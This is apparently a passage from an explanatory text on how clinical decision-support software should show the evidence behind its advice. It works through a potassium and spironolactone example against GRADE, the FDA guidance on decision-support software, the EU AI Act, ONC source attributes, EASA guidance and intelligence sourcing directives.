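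The ward display does fairly well on identification. It gives the morning's potassium reading, which is current as long as nobody has treated the patient since, because potassium can change within hours. But it gives no version or date for the protocol, so the doctor can't tell whether the limit of 6.0 is still in force.

On data quality it fails, because the sample was damaged and the screen doesn't show it.

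The evidence on the screen may not fully apply to this patient. The potassium reading is the patient's own, but a limit that suits most people with heart failure may be too high for someone whose kidneys are failing quickly, because their potassium may keep rising. The screen shows no kidney results, so the doctor would have to look for them elsewhere.

Besides the laboratory's comment, contrary evidence could include a normal heart trace or a potassium of 4.9 the day before. Whether the software finds this evidence depends partly on how it searches. A query about reasons to stop spironolactone will mostly retrieve reasons to stop it, so the software should run a second query about reasons to continue it. The display also fails on missing evidence, because it doesn't state which records the software searched.

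Independence matters because agreement between sources means little if they share an error. Suppose the probability that a patient's potassium is above 6.0 is 20 per cent before any test, or odds of 1 to 4, and a high reading is four times as likely if the potassium is above that limit as if it is below. One high reading multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 50 per cent. A second high reading with unrelated errors multiplies the odds by 4 again and raises the probability to 80 per cent. A nursing note that copies the first reading leaves it at 50 per cent. Two high readings from samples taken with the same tight tourniquet in place give a probability somewhere between 50 and 80 per cent, because the tourniquet may have raised both. The ward display has two sources, the reading and the protocol, but the protocol can't confirm the reading, so the display's only evidence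 about the patient is one blood sample.

The doctor on the ward has time to read two short sources and the laboratory's comment, and can usually repeat the test. If the heart trace already shows signs of a dangerous potassium level, waiting for a new sample could do more harm than treating a false alarm. The trace then becomes part of the evidentiary basis, and the doctor can act at once.

### Rating the research with GRADE

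A protocol can be current and relevant and still rest on weak research. Medical panels often rate research using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome, such as death, they consider all the studies together and rate their certainty in the result as high, moderate, low or very low.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies starts at low, because patients who received a treatment may differ in other ways from those who didn't. The panel can then lower the rating for five reasons:

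- *Risk of bias*: flaws in how researchers ran the studies may have distorted the results.
- *Inconsistency*: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- *Indirectness*: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question.
- *Imprecision*: there are too few patients or events to pin down the effect.
- *Publication bias*: studies with unwelcome results may have stayed unpublished.

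The panel can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

The main evidence that spironolactone reduces deaths in severe heart failure comes from a randomised trial, the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (1999), so its rating starts at high. But the trial excluded people whose potassium was above 5.0 at enrolment, so the evidence is indirect for a patient whose true level is 5.6, and a panel might lower the rating by one level. The evidence for the limit of 6.0 is probably weaker, because trials have used such limits as safety rules for all participants, which doesn't show whether a different limit would have worked better.

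In GRADE, a panel rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. The strength also depends on the balance of benefits and harms, patients' preferences and costs. A panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence if the danger is grave, so a screen that shows only "strong recommendation" may make the evidence seem more certain than it is. The ratings also apply to the research and not to the patient's data, which may be unreliable (for example, because of a bad blood sample) even when the studies behind the protocol are good.

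### The FDA's four criteria

In the United States, a doctor's ability to review the basis of an output helps to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document of 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the law. Software falls outside the definition only if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

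1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables them to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

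The FDA's examples involving potassium show which software counts as a device. Software that converts a test's electrical response into a potassium level is a device, but a potassium level already in the patient's record is medical information. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can fall outside device regulation if it also meets the fourth criterion. Advice about spironolactone based on a recorded potassium level seems similar.

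The wording of the advice could still be a problem. The FDA's third criterion allows recommendations but not a specific directive. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. But the ward software displays only "stop the drug", although repeating the test is an obvious alternative. A list that included the repeat test would fit the criterion better.

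### What independent review requires

The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways. The FDA recommends that they identify the software's purpose, its intended users and its intended patients, and provide several kinds of information in plain language:

- *Inputs*: which data the software needs, how staff should obtain them, why they are relevant, and what quality they must have.
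- *Algorithm*: the general approach, such as an expert panel's rules, a statistical model or machine learning, in enough detail for the intended user.
- *Validation data*: whose data the developer used, whether it kept development and validation data separate, how well the software performed in clinical studies, and for which groups its performance is untested or varies widely.
- *The patient*: relevant facts about this patient and what remains unknown, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

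The first three describe the product, so a developer can write them once and put them in the labelling, but the last has to change with each patient. The FDA adds that users benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the conditions in a guideline. It also recommends showing the most important information first and making the rest available on request, to avoid overloading the reader.

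The ward display falls short of these recommendations because it hides a known fault in its main input. The FDA gives a good example for comparison in its description of software that lists treatments for kidney failure. That software identifies the guideline it uses, shows how the patient meets the guideline's conditions and indicates whether any expected data were missing.

Two other examples in the guidance fail. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The decision isn't urgent, and the developer has identified the users and patients. But the software doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record, how the cases were distributed across sites and types of patient, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. The other ranks treatments for depression. It discloses its inputs, but it fails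 because users can't read the full studies behind the ranking, and because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or considerations such as the drugs' warnings.

The FDA therefore asks for support, and in the mammogram example it also comes close to asking for faithfulness. A developer can't honestly list the variables that influenced a recommendation without finding out which ones did. But the guidance contains no test of whether the listed variables had that influence, such as changing an input and running the software again. A developer could present a ranking from one of the attribution methods described earlier, even if another method would rank the inputs differently.

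Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter how much of the basis for its output it shows. The FDA reasons that the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis, and that automation bias increases under urgency. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, and so is software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for similar software that estimates a patient's future risk. The trauma display that Mastrianni and colleagues tested would also fail the criterion, because clinicians had about two minutes to decide.

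### Regulated whatever the screen shows

The four criteria determine whether software falls outside device regulation, not whether its evidentiary basis is adequate. A program that analyses chest X-rays fails the first criterion even if it shows similar confirmed cases, a complete provenance record and a causal test of every highlighted region. Its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, depending on the risk.

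The FDA treats a single test result as medical information but repeated measurements close together as a pattern. So software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration is a device, as is software that estimates the size of a heart attack from blood tests over 24 hours. Software that interprets a daily set of blood tests and suggests options for intravenous fluids can fall outside the definition. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between these cases. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is also a device, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals.

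For exempt software, the law relies on the doctor's review instead of the FDA's, so an exemption doesn't mean the evidence is good. In one of the experiments described earlier, most participants never opened the sources. If a doctor doesn't open them either, neither the doctor nor the FDA has checked the output.

### Other rules on evidence and explanation

Rules elsewhere differ in what they require developers or analysts to show:

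| Rule | Status | Support | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, but application postponed | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Law, for certain decisions | Partly | Partly |
| US source attributes for health software | Current rule, with a proposal to remove it | No | No |
| European aviation guidance on AI | Proposed and not binding | No explicit test | Partly |
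| US intelligence directives 203 and 206 | Directives of 2015 | Yes | Partly |

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates high-risk systems, including those used for emergency patient triage and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as medical devices. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it properly. The supplier's instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and input data, but they must include information for explaining an output only "where applicable". Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias and overriding its output. Neither article requires a source for each output or a test of what drove it, so a supplier could describe how damaged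 samples generally affect accuracy without the screen showing that a particular patient's sample was damaged.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that used the AI must explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. This is partly a requirement of faithfulness to the organisation's decision, rather than to the model's calculation. A patient whom triage software sent to the back of the queue might have this right. The patient on spironolactone probably wouldn't, because the article covers a specific list of uses and ordinary drug advice isn't on it. The explanation also comes after the decision, too late to help the doctor check the advice.

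The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates apply to Articles 13 and 14. It is less clear when patients can rely on Article 86, because it is in a different chapter but depends on the same list of high-risk uses.

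### Source attributes in US health software

In the American rule on "source attributes", *source* refers to facts about a tool. ONC (2024), the federal office that runs a certification programme for health-record software, revised its requirements for decision support in January 2024. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the attributes include the tool's developer, funding, revision dates, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Users must be able to read them in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

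Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the purpose is to let users judge for themselves whether a predictive tool is fair, valid, effective and safe. The attributes can help a hospital choose a product, but they are the same for every patient. In the potassium case, they could show that the developer tested the software on 50,000 adults, but not that this morning's sample was damaged.

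Certification is voluntary, but it reaches more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians, according to the National Law Review. The requirements may soon disappear, because ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes to remove what the office calls AI "model cards". The proposal was not yet final in late August 2026. The change would take effect on the same date as the final rule, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI as two of the office's reasons.

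The complaint about usefulness is plausible for a doctor on a ward round, who needs facts about the patient more than a description of the training data. It is a weaker objection to giving that description to the hospital staff who choose and monitor the software, because they can't judge whether a model suits their patients without knowing whose data went into it.

### Explanations for pilots and investigators

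The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. EASA (2026) opened the third issue of its concept paper on AI for comment until 12 August 2026. The paper isn't law, and EASA said the previous issue, from March 2024, was not yet definitive guidance. The agency has separately proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, describes explainability there as an AI's ability to give people enough information about how it reached a result. The paper divides it by audience. Operational explainability gives pilots, controllers and other users the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment. Development explainability gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators a deeper technical view.

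This aim is closer to faithfulness than to support, because it concerns how the system reached its result. An investigator would need to know that after a wrong warning about an engine. The crew, like the crew at Kegworth, would first need to know which engine was failing and which gauges showed it. A list of abnormal gauges could help them even if the neural network had relied on something else, while a faithful explanation of the network could be useless to them.

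In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for explanations that suit the safety and operational context. It warns that putting a person in the loop isn't enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. This is similar to the FDA's concern about time, but EASA allows for a short explanation in an emergency, whereas the FDA treats urgency as a reason to regulate the software.

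### Sourcing in intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies have the most demanding sourcing rules compared here, although they developed them for human analysts. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the agencies concluded that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, relying largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another source's reporting a fabrication but had not withdrawn it, so analysts kept using it. The fabrication notice had the same function as the laboratory's comment in the potassium case and was lost in much the same way.

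Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, express their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. It also requires them to distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in that estimate. The potassium screen could make the same distinction. A doctor can reasonably put the chance of dangerous potassium at 20 per cent while having little confidence in that number, because a new sample could change it completely.

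Under Directive 206 (2015), analysts cite their sources in endnotes and describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its access, possible bias or age. In a summary statement, they can also assess the sources as a whole and identify those that matter most. For the ward, such a statement might read, "This advice rests on one potassium reading from a damaged sample. No second reading is available."

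Under the directives, sources should support the analyst's judgement and be the ones it is based on. The second condition is close to faithfulness, but the directives include no test of whether a source influenced the judgement, so endnotes from an analyst or a language model would not prove what did.

### Can validation replace evidence about the case?

All of these rules assume that people need some information about how an output was produced or why they should accept it. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine often does without such information. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they use lithium for mood disorders though how it works is still uncertain. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also misled doctors. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete,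 careful tests of a system's accuracy in its intended use can matter more than an explanation of its results.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They argue that current methods can't reassure a doctor that a particular output is correct. Heat maps on X-rays, for example, leave doctors to guess what the model responded to, as the video graph did in the cerebral palsy study. They recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals. They see explanations as more useful to developers and auditors than to a doctor treating a patient.

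Showing the evidence behind an output is no substitute for measuring how often the output is right. Anyone could check the arithmetic of the NEWS2 score, but in the Sheffield results the score still missed almost half of the urgent cases.

The main reply is that an overall accuracy figure can mislead doctors about unusual patients. Suppose a developer validates the ward software on 1,000 patients and finds its advice correct for 960 of them, or 96 per cent. The advice was correct for 931 of the 950 patients with sound blood samples, but for only 29 of the 50 with damaged samples, or 58 per cent. A doctor who knows only the overall result will expect the advice for a patient with a damaged sample to be right 96 per cent of the time. If the doctor also sees the laboratory's comment that the sample was damaged, they will know that 58 per cent is a better estimate.

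Reporting results for damaged samples separately would help, but someone still has to see the comment to know which result applies. Separate results also require a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate in a group is below 1 per cent, a developer needs to test about 300 patients from that group and find no errors. Few hospitals could find 300 patients who have a damaged sample, failing kidneys and an uncommon combination of drugs.

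Faulty inputs are a different problem, because the software may be working exactly as it did in the trial. A model validated on sound readings can't be expected to give sound advice about a false one. London's comparison with aspirin helps here. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works still checks that the tablet is aspirin, that the patient has no bleeding ulcer, and that the record belongs to the right person. Trials justify the drug's general use, but the doctor needs these checks to justify giving it to this patient. Neither London's argument nor Ghassemi and colleagues' gives a hospital any reason to hide a laboratory comment, since both are mainly objections to explanations of how the model works.

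The argument from accountability concerns what happens after a mistake. A patient harmed when a doctor stopped a drug can reasonably ask why the doctor stopped it. The fact that the software is right 96 per cent of the time explains only why the doctor was inclined to trust it. The patient would also want to know whether the doctor could have found the damaged sample. An investigator needs the reading, the comment and the version of the protocol to decide whether the laboratory, the software or the doctor was at fault. If the hospital kept only validation results, it could count such failures but would struggle to trace their causes.

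Facts about the case can also tempt people to overrule good advice. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl discussed a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. If the man has just broken his leg, anyone would be right to ignore the formula. But people may treat too many facts like the broken leg and overrule the formula when they shouldn't. A hospital can check whether its doctors are doing this by recording the reason each time one rejects the software's advice, and then comparing the outcomes. It may find, for example, that overruling helps when the reason is a damaged sample but not when the reason is that the patient "looks well".

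In aviation, how much validation a tool needs already depends on how thoroughly its outputs are checked. EASA suggests that a software tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output for safety without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

The same approach would suit a hospital. A doctor can check the potassium advice by reading the laboratory's comment and repeating the test, so the display should make both easy. For a prediction that a patient will deteriorate tonight, the hospital must rely mainly on validation, but the screen should still show if an oxygen sensor is disconnected or a blood test is missing, because either could mean that the validation results don't apply.
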